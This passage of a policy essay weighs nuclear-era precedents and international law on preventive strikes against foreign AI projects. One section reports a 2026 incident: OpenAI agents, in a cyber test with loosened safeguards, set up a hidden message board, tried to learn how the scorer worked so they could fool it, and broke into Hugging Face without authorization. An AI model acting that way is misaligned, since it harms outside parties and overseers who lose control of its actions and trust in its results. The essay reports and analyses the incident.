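Chang also argued that Kennedy had worked from the beginning to divide China from the Soviet Union. Wang (2020) notes that later historians have revised that claim, but whether Kennedy would have attacked is a separate question.

The attack plans alone are weak evidence that Kennedy meant to use them. His instruction to Harriman is better evidence, because asking Khrushchev whether he would accept American action revealed that Kennedy was considering an attack on a Soviet ally. Kennedy would hardly have taken that risk if he weren't serious. But he never ordered an attack, and his questions to Chiang suggest that he would have wanted a much better plan first. He died five months before Robert Johnson completed the study of an attack, so nobody can know whether it would have changed his mind.

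### What the superpowers did agree on

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the test ban on August 5, 1963. It covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The Americans wanted inspections to tell underground tests apart from earthquakes, and Khrushchev would not allow even one. He compared Western inspectors to a cat that promised to eat only mice even though there was bacon in the room. Banning the other three kinds of test needed no inspections, so Washington and Moscow could agree to it with very little trust.

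China refused to sign the treaty and tested a bomb in the atmosphere fourteen months later, so the treaty failed at what Kennedy had called its main purpose. It still restrained the countries that signed and gave the superpowers some practice in writing rules together.

Washington and Moscow took five more years to agree on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Washington let the plan for a multilateral force lapse in the mid-1960s, which removed Moscow's main objection, and in August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on July 1, 1968. Its terms favored the two governments that had drafted it. Countries that had tested before 1967 counted as nuclear-weapon states, and all others that joined had to forgo nuclear weapons. China had tested before the cutoff, so it counted as a legitimate nuclear power under the treaty,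 though it did not join until 1992.

By 1969 Moscow had changed its view of the Chinese bomb. China had the hydrogen bomb, and Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border that March. Hughes had thought the Soviets might use force under conditions close to these. On August 18, Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities.

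The Americans gave no encouragement. Richard Nixon was now president and hoped to improve relations with China, and in September a senior State Department official said publicly that a major escalation would deeply concern the United States. The Soviets did not attack, and border talks began in October. According to Burr and Richelson, it remains uncertain whether Moscow meant to strike, and at least one author has argued that Nixon seriously considered giving tacit support. Within six years, each superpower had asked the other about using force when its own fear was greatest, and each time the other had more to lose by agreeing.

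The United States and the Soviet Union had their clearest success against a third country in August 1977. Moscow told Washington that a Soviet satellite had found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert, and the Americans confirmed it with their own photographs. Moscow made the matter public, while the United States, Britain, France and West Germany pressed South Africa, which depended on Western trade and technology. On August 23 President Jimmy Carter announced that South Africa had promised not to test.

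Nobody had to threaten an attack to stop South Africa's nuclear test. Two hostile intelligence services had reached the same conclusion, so the evidence was hard to dismiss as one side's propaganda. Moscow also had no alliance with South Africa to protect. But the pressure stopped only the test, and South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, which it gave up around 1990 for its own reasons.

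### A third country's AI project

If the United States and China both came to fear an AI project in a third country, the nuclear cases suggest that they could share intelligence, press that country's government and cut off its chip supply well before they could agree to bomb the project. Their shared fear would not be enough for them to use force together if one of them was allied with that country or thought the danger was still years away.

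The third country could easily be a friend of the United States, and the data center could belong to an American company. Beijing would then ask Washington for permission to attack it. American officials tend to imagine themselves making the request, as Kennedy did, but in this case they would be in Khrushchev's position. Each side would also want something in return. In 1963 that was a concession on the multilateral force, and today China might ask for an end to American chip controls.

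The comparison with AI fails most clearly on who has the technology. In 1963 both superpowers already had nuclear weapons, and China was trying to catch up. The two strongest powers today also have the most advanced AI projects, so a pact between them to police everyone else would not cover the most likely sources of danger. Robert Johnson did not think the world would accept an attack on China while the nuclear powers kept making bombs. A smaller country could object on the same grounds if Washington and Beijing forbade it to train large models while their own companies continued.

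Deterrence also worked against a nuclear-armed China, but it might not work for AI. China's leaders controlled their weapons and wanted to survive, and they proved more cautious than Kennedy had feared. Burr and Richelson think it hardly disputable that an attack would have done far more harm than good. This history is strong evidence against attacking a rival merely because it may become more powerful, but much weaker evidence against stopping a project for fear that its makers will lose control of it.

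A ban on training would also be harder to monitor than the 1963 test ban. Aircraft collected radioactive debris from China's first explosion on more than thirty flights, and within days American scientists knew what material the bomb used. A developer can finish training a dangerous model without producing any comparable signal.

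## Can the leading AI power judge its rivals fairly?

The state best placed to stop a foreign AI project usually gains from stopping it, whether or not the project is dangerous. For example, if the United States bombed a Chinese data center, it would set back its main competitor even if its warnings about the data center were wrong. That conflict of interest can distort a decision even if every official involved is honest.

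Suppose that an AI disaster would do 100 units of harm, that an attack on the foreign project would certainly prevent it, and that the attack would do 40 units of harm, counting both destruction and the risk of war. A neutral judge would attack only if the chance of disaster was above 40 percent. A government that also expected a benefit worth 20 units from its rival's setback would attack if the chance was above 20 percent.

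The same government could close a project at home with a court order. If the lost benefits were only 10, a neutral judge would close it once the risk reached 10 percent. But if the government also counted 30 for the loss of its lead, it would wait until the risk reached 40 percent. It would bomb a foreign laboratory at a risk of 20 percent, half of what it tolerated at home, although a neutral judge would wait until the risk abroad reached 40 percent, four times the threshold for closing a project at home.

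The numbers are made up, but the problem is real for the United States, whose own companies may be running the most dangerous projects.

### Trouble at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and had relaxed its usual safeguards for the test. The agents were not supposed to have access to the internet or to one another.

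OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some of these were impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They turned a server that supplied software packages into a message board, made it fetch things from the internet, and shared what they learned. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board and 700 in the attack. They think the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Some agents went ahead with the attack after noting in their reasoning that it was probably unauthorized.

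OpenAI was slow to understand what its agents were doing. One of its teams saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a security problem in early July did not grasp how much the agents were communicating. They accidentally wiped the board when they rebuilt the server, and the agents soon made another. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents.

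OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It quarantined the model that had driven most of the attack, delayed its frontier training runs, and said it would slow the growth of its models' abilities when its safeguards needed time to catch up. It had never intended to release the quarantined model, which shows that a laboratory can endanger outsiders with a system it keeps to itself.

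If the agents had come from a laboratory in Hangzhou, many people in Washington would have seen the incident as a Chinese cyberattack on an American company. Some would have asked whether it was safe to let the laboratory keep running, and Chinese officials can ask the same question about OpenAI.

A government that looked for dangerous projects only abroad would have missed the one at OpenAI. These events are not evidence that American laboratories are more careless than Chinese ones, because OpenAI published a long account and let outsiders investigate, while similar trouble at a more secretive laboratory might never come to light.

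### The Baruch Plan

The United States had a similar conflict of interest in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs and wanted to prevent others from building them. On June 14, Bernard Baruch, a longtime presidential adviser, presented an American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech.

Baruch proposed an international authority that would take control of the world's uranium and thorium and own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb. It would license and inspect other atomic activities, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. He argued that this would make inspection easier, because if only the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, any country seen running one would obviously be breaking the rules.

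Baruch also wanted penalties fixed in advance. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that this went much further than the American report he drew on. Any permanent member of the Security Council could veto a punishment, and he wanted to remove that veto in cases where a country had broken its promises about atomic energy. He estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and he warned that this left little time for debate.

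The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working and the penalties were in place. It would then stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and give the authority its technical knowledge.

Andrei Gromyko, then the Soviet representative, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would first ban the use and production of atomic weapons, then destroy all stocks within three months of ratifying the treaty, according to a US government summary in the ICAAD archive. The Security Council would punish violators, and Moscow would keep its veto there. That summer, Gromyko told a committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that it could not guarantee peace (N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*).

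To the Soviet Union, the order of steps in the American plan looked like a trap. One of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium, so the Soviets would have to reveal their deposits and admit foreign inspectors while the United States still had the bomb. Baruch also made American compliance subject to US "constitutional processes", which might have let the Senate delay it. He did want the charter to set the stages or say how to move between them, which would have limited the room for delay. But the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a way to preserve the American monopoly, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

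Moscow also had good reason to want a veto. At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. With that balance of votes, a Soviet government without a veto could expect to lose most disputes about its own conduct.

Washington thought the Soviet sequence was just as unfair. The United States was rapidly sending its soldiers home and believed that Soviet troops threatened Europe, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its atomic bombs, its main counterweight to those troops, before anyone could check whether Moscow was building its own, and Moscow could veto any punishment for violations. That autumn, a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his country appeared to oppose any verification. A few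 weeks later, in November, Stalin approved adding permanent international inspection within the Security Council system to the Soviet position. This answered part of the American complaint but left the veto in place.

Each government was asking the other to give up its protection first. A fairer sequence might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had begun a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin knew President Harry Truman would not give up American weapons either. But the American sequence made it easy for Moscow to refuse without admitting this, since the Soviets could plausibly call the controls a cover for an American monopoly.

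### A bargain among unequals

Baruch had promised that even the United States would end up without bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty demanded less of the nuclear powers. Countries without the bomb promised not to acquire it and to let inspectors check their civilian nuclear plants. In return, they were to have access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate toward disarmament. The treaty set no deadline and did not require the nuclear powers to accept the same inspections. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that the United States, China and Russia are now approaching a three-way arms race.

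In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman combine two explanations for why so many countries accepted the lopsided nonproliferation treaty. Most countries would rather live without the bomb than in a world full of nuclear powers, so for them the treaty was worth keeping. A few wanted the bomb anyway, and the two superpowers acted as a cartel to coerce them. The superpowers could manage this only because there were few countries to coerce. The others could safely comply because they expected the superpowers to stop their neighbors from getting ahead.

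In this account, the United States and the Soviet Union colluded after their newly nuclear allies, France and China, became troublesome. According to Maddux's (2017) summary in *Article Review Forum 68*, the historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that Soviet fear of West Germany and the growing vulnerability of both superpowers mattered more. In both explanations, the superpowers acted in their own interest.

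The United States also favored some countries. It tried to stop Israel, South Africa and Pakistan from building nuclear weapons, and when that failed, it pressed them to hide the weapons and not to test them. Julia Macdonald, a reviewer in the same forum, suspects that it would have gone further, perhaps by withholding fighter jets from Israel, if these countries had been less useful. Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, said of American objections to Pakistan's program that "we will now set that aside for the time being."

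Yet Coe and Vaynman conclude that this biased system substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, contrary to what earlier studies found. An unfair rule can evidently work if most countries prefer it to no rule.

That kind of consent would be harder to win for limits on AI. A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep nuclear power, but the same large model may be useful for both medical research and cyberattacks. A country that didn't share the fear of superintelligence would therefore lose much more by giving up large training runs than countries lost by giving up the bomb.

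### Two judges instead of one

A council led by the United States and China, as in MIRI's draft treaty, would correct some of the bias. The United States could not easily get the council to condemn a Chinese company on weak evidence, because China would have to agree. But the two governments could overlook each other's violations, and neither would have much reason to defend a third country that was competing with both.

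Suppose India asked the council to raise the limit on training so it could build a large medical model. The United States and China might refuse because they thought the model was dangerous, or because they did not want another competitor. India would have no vote and no good way to tell which reason was the real one.

The draft is fairer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty in one important way, because the two leading powers would obey the same training limits as everyone else. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its technological lead. But the two powers would still have much of the world's computing power and many of its best AI researchers, and their companies would be ready to start again whenever the council raised the limits.

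The plan can't work unless the countries outside the coalition cooperate. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if only those two countries stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They expect other governments to join once they understand the danger. The coalition could offer security and access to AI infrastructure to countries that joined, and impose sanctions on those that held out. Coe and Vaynman found a similar combination in the nuclear case, and both depend on most countries being willing to comply.

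Vaynman has since applied the cartel idea to AI with Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. The two doubt that one dominant state could set the rules, because AI development is too widespread. They think even the United States and China together would not be enough, since the European Union and others have significant capabilities and private companies may matter as much as governments. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies whose members would follow one set of rules and impose stricter ones on outsiders. A group of nuclear exporters has long worked this way, and it kept sensitive technology from India until 2008.

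Members of the AI cartel would make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI, perhaps with digital watermarks or separate hardware, so that governments would have less reason to suspect each other of hiding weapons. Companies would join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. American chemical manufacturers supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside it could have cost them $600 million a year.

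This would add judges, but they would not be neutral, because companies would help write rules for their competitors. Vaynman and Volpe themselves note that some schemes that seem to promote responsible behavior could entrench the industry's leaders. Their aim is also narrower than a halt. Labels on military AI would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which began with a company's test of its own models.

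The proposal also assumes that reaching AGI first would not give any state a massive advantage over its adversaries. Vaynman and Volpe say that if this is wrong, the temptation to cheat could make cooperation impossible. So the cartel is most likely to work when governments have little reason to consider a preventive attack.

### How a leading state could earn trust

A leading state would be most convincing if it stopped its own dangerous projects before demanding that others stop theirs. It would still want to keep a cheating rival from overtaking it, but an attack could no longer put the leading state's companies further ahead. That would remove much of the gain that distorts its judgment.

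Stopping first would also be less drastic than what Gromyko asked of the Americans. A developer that pauses a training run keeps its chips and the partly trained model, so it can resume quickly. The United States could pause its largest runs for three months and invite China to do the same. If China carried on, the United States would lose about half its lead, based on MIRI's estimate of how long that lead is. But because the Americans could easily start again, Beijing would want to see for itself that they had stopped.

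That would require inspectors to work in Tennessee on the same terms as in Inner Mongolia. American companies have more secrets worth stealing, so they would risk more. Vaynman and Volpe think checking limits on the models themselves would probably expose algorithms and training data, and that governments would find this risk too great. MIRI's draft reduces the problem by limiting computing power instead, although its inspectors would still see some code and data. Equal rules would also make violations clearer, as Baruch saw. If large training runs were illegal everywhere, any that an inspector found would be a violation, regardless of who was running it.

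Sharing the benefits of AI would do more to win over smaller countries than to reassure a rival great power. The authority Baruch proposed would have promoted peaceful uses of atomic energy and placed its plants around the world, and an AI coalition could likewise give poorer members computing power and access to existing models. But a country whose hospitals depended on American or Chinese computers might hesitate to accuse the government that controlled them, since that government could cut off its access.

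Neutral judges are harder to find in AI than in most fields, because many of the people with the right skills work for the companies under suspicion. Baruch wanted the authority he proposed to recruit its staff internationally and do its own research, so that it would know more about atomic energy than any government. An AI inspectorate that did its own research might have to build the kind of systems it was supposed to prevent.

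The investigation at OpenAI is a small example of what outsiders can do. Wijk and colleagues, two of them from the nonprofit evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at the company and had more than 1,000 agent transcripts. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. They learned a lot about how the agents had behaved.

But OpenAI decided which dates the investigators could cover and could remove non-public information from their report. Their remit did not include the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own network. They say that some of their drafting decisions were influenced by a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, although they stand by their conclusions. Inspectors who might have to justify an attack would need access that the suspect could not restrict in this way.

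### Is a biased enforcer better than none?

A state that would benefit from stopping a rival's AI project may be biased, but it can still be right that the project is dangerous. If the United States had good evidence of a reckless project in China and nobody else could stop it, waiting for a neutral enforcer might mean that nobody acted in time.

The nuclear record gives this argument some support, since two self-interested superpowers slowed the spread of the bomb. But China behaved much less recklessly with the bomb than Kennedy had feared, which suggests that a leading power can overestimate the danger a rival poses.

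Selective enforcement is harder to justify for AI than for nuclear weapons. Each country that doesn't get nuclear weapons probably makes nuclear war a little less likely, so an enforcer that spares its friends still does some good. But if one escaped superintelligence could kill everyone, a government that destroyed five foreign projects and continued its own more advanced one might achieve little beyond removing its competitors.

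Defenders of the leading power could answer that, with no rival close behind, it could slow down and make its own system safe. That is possible, but its companies would still want to make money and its generals would still want better weapons. A government that meant to slow down could bind itself to a public limit before it attacked anyone, and other states would have good reason to distrust one that refused.

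## What does international law allow?

The governments that founded the United Nations in 1945 did not want each state to decide for itself when war was justified. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force abroad to defend itself or another state against an armed attack, or with the authorization of the Security Council. It may also use force on another state's territory with that state's consent. Bombing a foreign data center because of what its owners might build does not easily fit any of these rules, and acting as a coalition does not by itself change that.

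### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits "the threat or use of force" against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Unless an exception applies, an airstrike on a data center clearly violates this rule, even if a company owns the building and the attackers want only to destroy chips, not take land. Just Security points out that AI has many uses and is not in itself a weapon, so a large training run is harder to portray as preparation for an attack than a missile test is.

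The ban also covers threats. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) advised in 1996 that if a use of force would be illegal, declaring a readiness to use it is illegal too. If Yudkowsky's imagined alliance announced that it would bomb an outsider's GPU farm, the announcement itself could be illegal.

Seizing chips on their way to a data center raises similar problems. Finucane and Ingber argue in *Blockade and Article 2(4) of the UN Charter* (2026) that the United States violated the Charter against four countries when it attacked neutral ships to enforce its blockade of Iran. A navy that used force to stop a freighter full of AI chips could likewise wrong both the buyer and the country whose flag the ship flew.

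### When sabotage counts as force

No treaty defines when a cyber operation counts as force. The usual guide is the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding study by lawyers convened by NATO's cyber defense center in Estonia. They compare the scale and effects of a cyber operation with those of an ordinary attack. By that test, malware that makes servers overheat and burn is force, just as bombing them would be. The lawyers agreed that Stuxnet, which broke Iranian centrifuges, was force but disagreed about whether it was serious enough to be an armed attack.

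Copying a model's weights is espionage. It is harder to say whether deleting the weights or corrupting the training data counts as force, since either could waste months of work without damaging any equipment. France has said that an operation with no physical effects might still count, but governments have not agreed on this. The answer also depends on the consequences for other people. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation* (2026) observes that AI is beginning to underpin key sectors and services. Deleting a model that runs part of a power grid could cause blackouts, while deleting a half-trained model would inconvenience only its developer. The unfinished systems that people fear most may therefore be the easiest to sabotage without using force in the legal sense.

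Such sabotage may still violate the target's sovereignty. But states can press an adversary in various ways without using force, and Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* lists sanctions, travel bans and "non-forcible cyber measures" among them.

### Is a training run an armed attack?

Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must report to the Security Council immediately. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the state also bears the burden of justifying what it did. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the ICJ held that only the "most grave forms" of force amount to an armed attack. Newswav's *Beyond the brink* applies the ruling to Iran, arguing that supplying weapons to an armed group abroad is not an armed attack.

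A laboratory three weeks from finishing a dangerous model is far from meeting the legal standard for an armed attack. Its computers are doing calculations in its own country, and its developers have hurt nobody abroad. If the finished system escaped and killed people, that would look more like an industrial disaster than an invasion. *Artificial Intelligence and the prohibition on the use of force* (Buchan, 2026) discusses intention and causation. Both would be hard to establish if an AI escaped. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. If agents did something similar across a border and caused many deaths, lawyers would argue over whether the developer's country had attacked anyone or had merely failed to control a company.

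Many governments accept that a state need not wait to be attacked before using force in self-defense. The classic test comes from the case of the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada when British forces crossed the border and destroyed it in 1837. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." Lawyers still cite his 1842 letter to the British envoy. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *The Legality of the Joint Kinetic Operation* (2026), a paper on the strikes on Iran, is a recent example. But the legal scholar Marko Milanovic told Middle East Eye that some states, especially in the Global South, reject even this limited right to act before an attack.

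Three weeks gives the threatened state plenty of time to deliberate, and it could ask for an inspection, take the matter to the Security Council or try to cut off the laboratory's supplies. Even an hour before the training run ends, no attack would be imminent.

### When waiting would remove the last chance

In Webster's time, a threatened country could usually see an army coming and survive the first attack. Both may be impossible with superintelligence, so a rule against acting before the harm is visible could prevent a country from acting until it is too late.

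According to *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, Israel, the United Kingdom and Australia have argued that imminence depends partly on whether a later response would come too late. Under this "last window of opportunity" reading, the case of the laboratory would depend partly on whether its neighbors could still protect themselves after the three weeks were up. They might not be able to if the developer meant to copy the finished model to fifty secret sites.

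But this reading only changes *when* a state may respond to an attack, and an attack must still be coming. Anyone who used it to justify bombing the laboratory would also have to treat a feared accident as an attack.

Supporters of a strike who fear domination by a rival can make a different argument. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* claims that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can itself be an act of war, so threatening to sabotage it is self-defense. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call such a response "preventive sabotage", a term that is accurate but would make the operation harder to defend legally. The AI Frontiers article predicts that norms will adapt to strategic realities, and they may. Under current law, however, seeking superiority is not an armed attack, and if it were, both sides in every arms race since 1945 would have had a right to strike.

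Another possibility is to revive the nineteenth-century right of self-preservation, which the law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen describe in Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran*. Under this right, a state's survival could override its other legal duties. Most lawyers think the Charter replaced it. But Shany and Cohen see traces of it in the ICJ's 1996 opinion, in which the court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be illegal when a state's survival was at stake. If superintelligence really would kill everyone, the case for self-preservation would be about as strong as one could imagine.

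Shany and Cohen consider its return "highly problematic" because governments would abuse it. A reply, *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, rejects it outright. The reply argues that it would benefit at most the few countries that can project great military power, and doubts that even supporters of the strikes on Iran would accept it as a universal rule. With AI, the United States would face that problem at once, because China and North Korea would have the same right.

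The plea of necessity doesn't require an enemy, but it offers weak support for bombing an AI project in another country. The UN's International Law Commission says a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. It illustrated this with the *Torrey Canyon*, an oil tanker that ran aground outside British waters in 1967. British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn its oil before more reached the coast, and no government protested. But that ship had been abandoned, while an attack on an AI project would hit a working building in another country. The commission also said that necessity cannot excuse breaking the most basic rules, including the ban on aggression.

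### How governments reacted to earlier strikes

Israel tested the preventive argument in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor. The Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, which condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. The United States voted for it. According to Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), the United States found no evidence that Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and held that a state's "military capacity to injure or even to destroy another State" was not enough to justify force. By the same reasoning, what a Chinese data center's models might be able to do would not justify bombing it. The council imposed no sanctions on Israel, however, so the condemnation had few consequences for it.

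When Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, few governments objected and the UN Security Council passed no resolution. The governments' silence is weak evidence of a new rule allowing preventive strikes, because Israel had made no legal claim for them to accept or reject. Israel did not admit the attack until 2018, and Syria denied that the building was a reactor.

The United States formally justified its 2003 invasion of Iraq by arguing that Iraq had materially breached the Security Council's ceasefire terms from the 1991 Gulf War, and that this breach gave it authority to invade. The war is nonetheless often remembered as a test of preventive self-defense. Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, called it illegal in 2004, by which time the intelligence about Iraq's weapons had proved false. The American administration openly favored acting early, yet it still preferred to claim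 the council's permission. A government that bombed an AI project today would have no such resolution to cite.

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear program on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined in nine days later, saying it was helping to defend Israel. The UN Security Council had authorized neither attack, and several members called Israel's illegal at an emergency meeting, according to Just Security. *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Opinio Juris, 2025) quotes the legal scholar Adil Ahmad Haque, who found no Iranian attack under way or about to happen. A minority of scholars were more sympathetic to Israel, including Michael Schmitt, an American expert on the law of war, who was open to calling its operation lawful anticipatory self-defense. Shany and Cohen thought the operation did not meet the test of imminence, but that Israel was already under attack by armed groups Iran supported.

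The United States and Israel struck Iran again on February 28, 2026. In the US Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026), Ambassador Michael Waltz told the Security Council that the operation continued an existing armed conflict and that it defended both Israel and American forces. He wrote that peaceful measures had failed, and that any judgment of whether an attack was imminent had to consider decades of Iranian conduct, going back to the 1979 seizure of the American embassy.

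The critic in Just Security, who once helped draft such letters, found this unconvincing. A ceasefire had ended the fighting in June 2025, so the February attack was a new use of force that needed its own justification. Omani mediators expected technical talks to continue the following week. The director of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned in March, writing that Iran had "posed no imminent threat to our nation." Schmitt, too, saw no justification this time. In November Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that future risks alone do not create a right of self-defense, according to EconoTimes' *Iran's Araghchi Challenges U.S. Legal Case for Feb. 28 Strikes* (2026).

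Many Western governments were far more forgiving than the lawyers. Canada and Australia supported the attack within hours, and Chancellor Friedrich Merz of Germany said this was not the time to lecture allies. Spain and Italy considered the attack illegal. China and Russia condemned it, and the African Union condemned both the attack and Iran's retaliation.

These governments might not tolerate a strike on an AI project. Iran had killed thousands of protesters in January and had few allies left. The United States could also cite attacks on its troops by groups that Iran backed, even if lawyers disagreed about the legal significance of those attacks. It would have no comparable record of violence to cite against a medical AI laboratory in India, or even against a Chinese AI company.

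### Can a treaty create the right?

In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues try to close the gap. They begin Article XII by invoking Article 51 of the UN Charter, and add that the speed and scale of the danger may require pre-emptive action. But they never mention an armed attack in the article. They require instead that the forbidden work be under way or imminent, and that work may be months away from harming anyone.

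The precedents in their commentary show that states sometimes use force to stop a technology, but they don't establish a legal right to do so either. The UN sanctions on Iran rested on Security Council decisions, not on self-defense. No government has publicly defended Stuxnet as lawful. The 2025 strikes on Iran are legally disputed, and so is the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, after Iraq obstructed UN weapons inspectors.

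Consent gives the draft a better foundation. A government may invite foreign forces to destroy something on its soil, and Article XII could serve as an advance invitation. The closest model is Article 4(h) of the African Union's founding treaty, which lets the union intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But the union's assembly must decide to intervene, whereas Article XII would let any single member decide. The African Union's members have also never put the power into practice.

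If China joined the AI agreement and later objected to an imminent American airstrike, lawyers would disagree about whether its earlier consent to force still counted. The UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it, and no treaty can authorize aggression. Consent would be easier to defend if the members had agreed to a specific measure, such as disabling a declared cluster after a council vote.

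Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. Article XII therefore gives members no rights against an outsider beyond whatever right of self-defense they already had. A state that had withdrawn could argue that it was no longer bound either, although the members would reply that it had accepted the withdrawal terms when it joined. A ban could eventually bind outsiders as customary law if states generally followed it because they believed the law required it. That usually takes many years, and a state that objected from the start might remain exempt.

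In 1964, Robert Johnson found that a nonproliferation treaty would not provide a legal basis for attacking China if China had not signed it. A coalition of a hundred countries would face the same problem if it attacked an AI project in a country that had not signed its treaty.

### What the Security Council could do

The UN Security Council can act even if no armed attack has occurred. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, it needs only to find a "threat to the peace", a phrase it has used broadly. In 2014, it applied the phrase to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. After such a finding, the council can order sanctions or authorize force, and its binding decisions apply to every UN member, whatever treaties that member has signed. In 2004, it required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. It could similarly require all states to respect a limit on AI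 training runs.

A UN Security Council decision to authorize force needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. If Washington and Beijing led the coalition, they would control two of the five vetoes. They could seek authorization against a secret data center in a country that no other permanent member would use its veto to protect. They would need Russia at least to abstain if the data center were in North Korea. The United States or China would veto the use of force against a data center on its own territory, such as one in Texas or Inner Mongolia.

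When a veto blocks the Security Council, the General Assembly can take up the matter under a 1950 resolution called Uniting for Peace. The Assembly can only recommend action, and lawyers disagree about whether its recommendation makes force legal. *Aggression, Plain and Simple* finds it plausible that it does and supports reviving the procedure. Even a failed vote would show how much support a strike had. The United States and Israel did not seek such a vote in 2026, and the article argues that they would have lost.

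A resolution on AI would need a rule to enforce, and much of what lawyers wrote about AI in 2026 was about how to make one. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, called for urgent international efforts to regulate AI. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argued that limits on frontier development can be verified and independently audited. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) compared a possible ban on superintelligence with the treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, but warned that the law cannot easily define a humanlike mind in computational terms. MIRI's draft avoids that problem by counting FLOP. Future of Citizenship (2026), in *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, asked how international law applies to the use of force to stop rogue AI.

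Chatham House, a London think tank, doubts that a binding rule will come soon. It argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its own industry by treaty, and that China can't accept inspectors who would need access to its companies' model weights. It thinks serious governance may come only after a crisis. Before then, a government might have to decide whether to strike under existing law.

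### Illegal but legitimate

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for eleven weeks to stop ethnic cleansing in Kosovo. The alliance had no Security Council authorization, since Russia would have vetoed it, and none of its members was under attack. An independent commission of experts later called the campaign "illegal but legitimate," meaning that NATO had broken the law but had a good enough reason.

Other governments gave that view some support at the time. Two days into the bombing, Russia asked the council to condemn it and lost by twelve votes to three. But many developing countries later rejected any right of humanitarian intervention without the council's approval. In the decades since, states have widely supported using force to stop atrocities only when the council has authorized it, as it did in Libya in 2011.

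Shany and Cohen suggest that the mild Western response to the 2026 strikes on Iran may reflect a view of them as "illegal but legitimate", like NATO's 1999 campaign in Kosovo. A reply to their paper calls this implausible, because NATO at least tailored its campaign to preventing atrocities, whereas the United States and Israel did not present theirs that way and consulted no international body. The reply seems more convincing, although it doesn't fully account for the approval that several governments expressed.

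An illegal strike on a data center could earn some of the acceptance that NATO's bombing received in 1999. It would help if many states took part, had published the limit beforehand, had kept to it themselves, and had tried the Security Council first. A single government that bombed its main competitor would meet few of these conditions. Even a broad coalition could not point to visible victims, as NATO could when television cameras filmed refugees crossing the border. The harm from an unfinished AI system would still be a prediction, and a government that doubted the prediction would see no justification for the bombing.

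## How strong must the evidence be?

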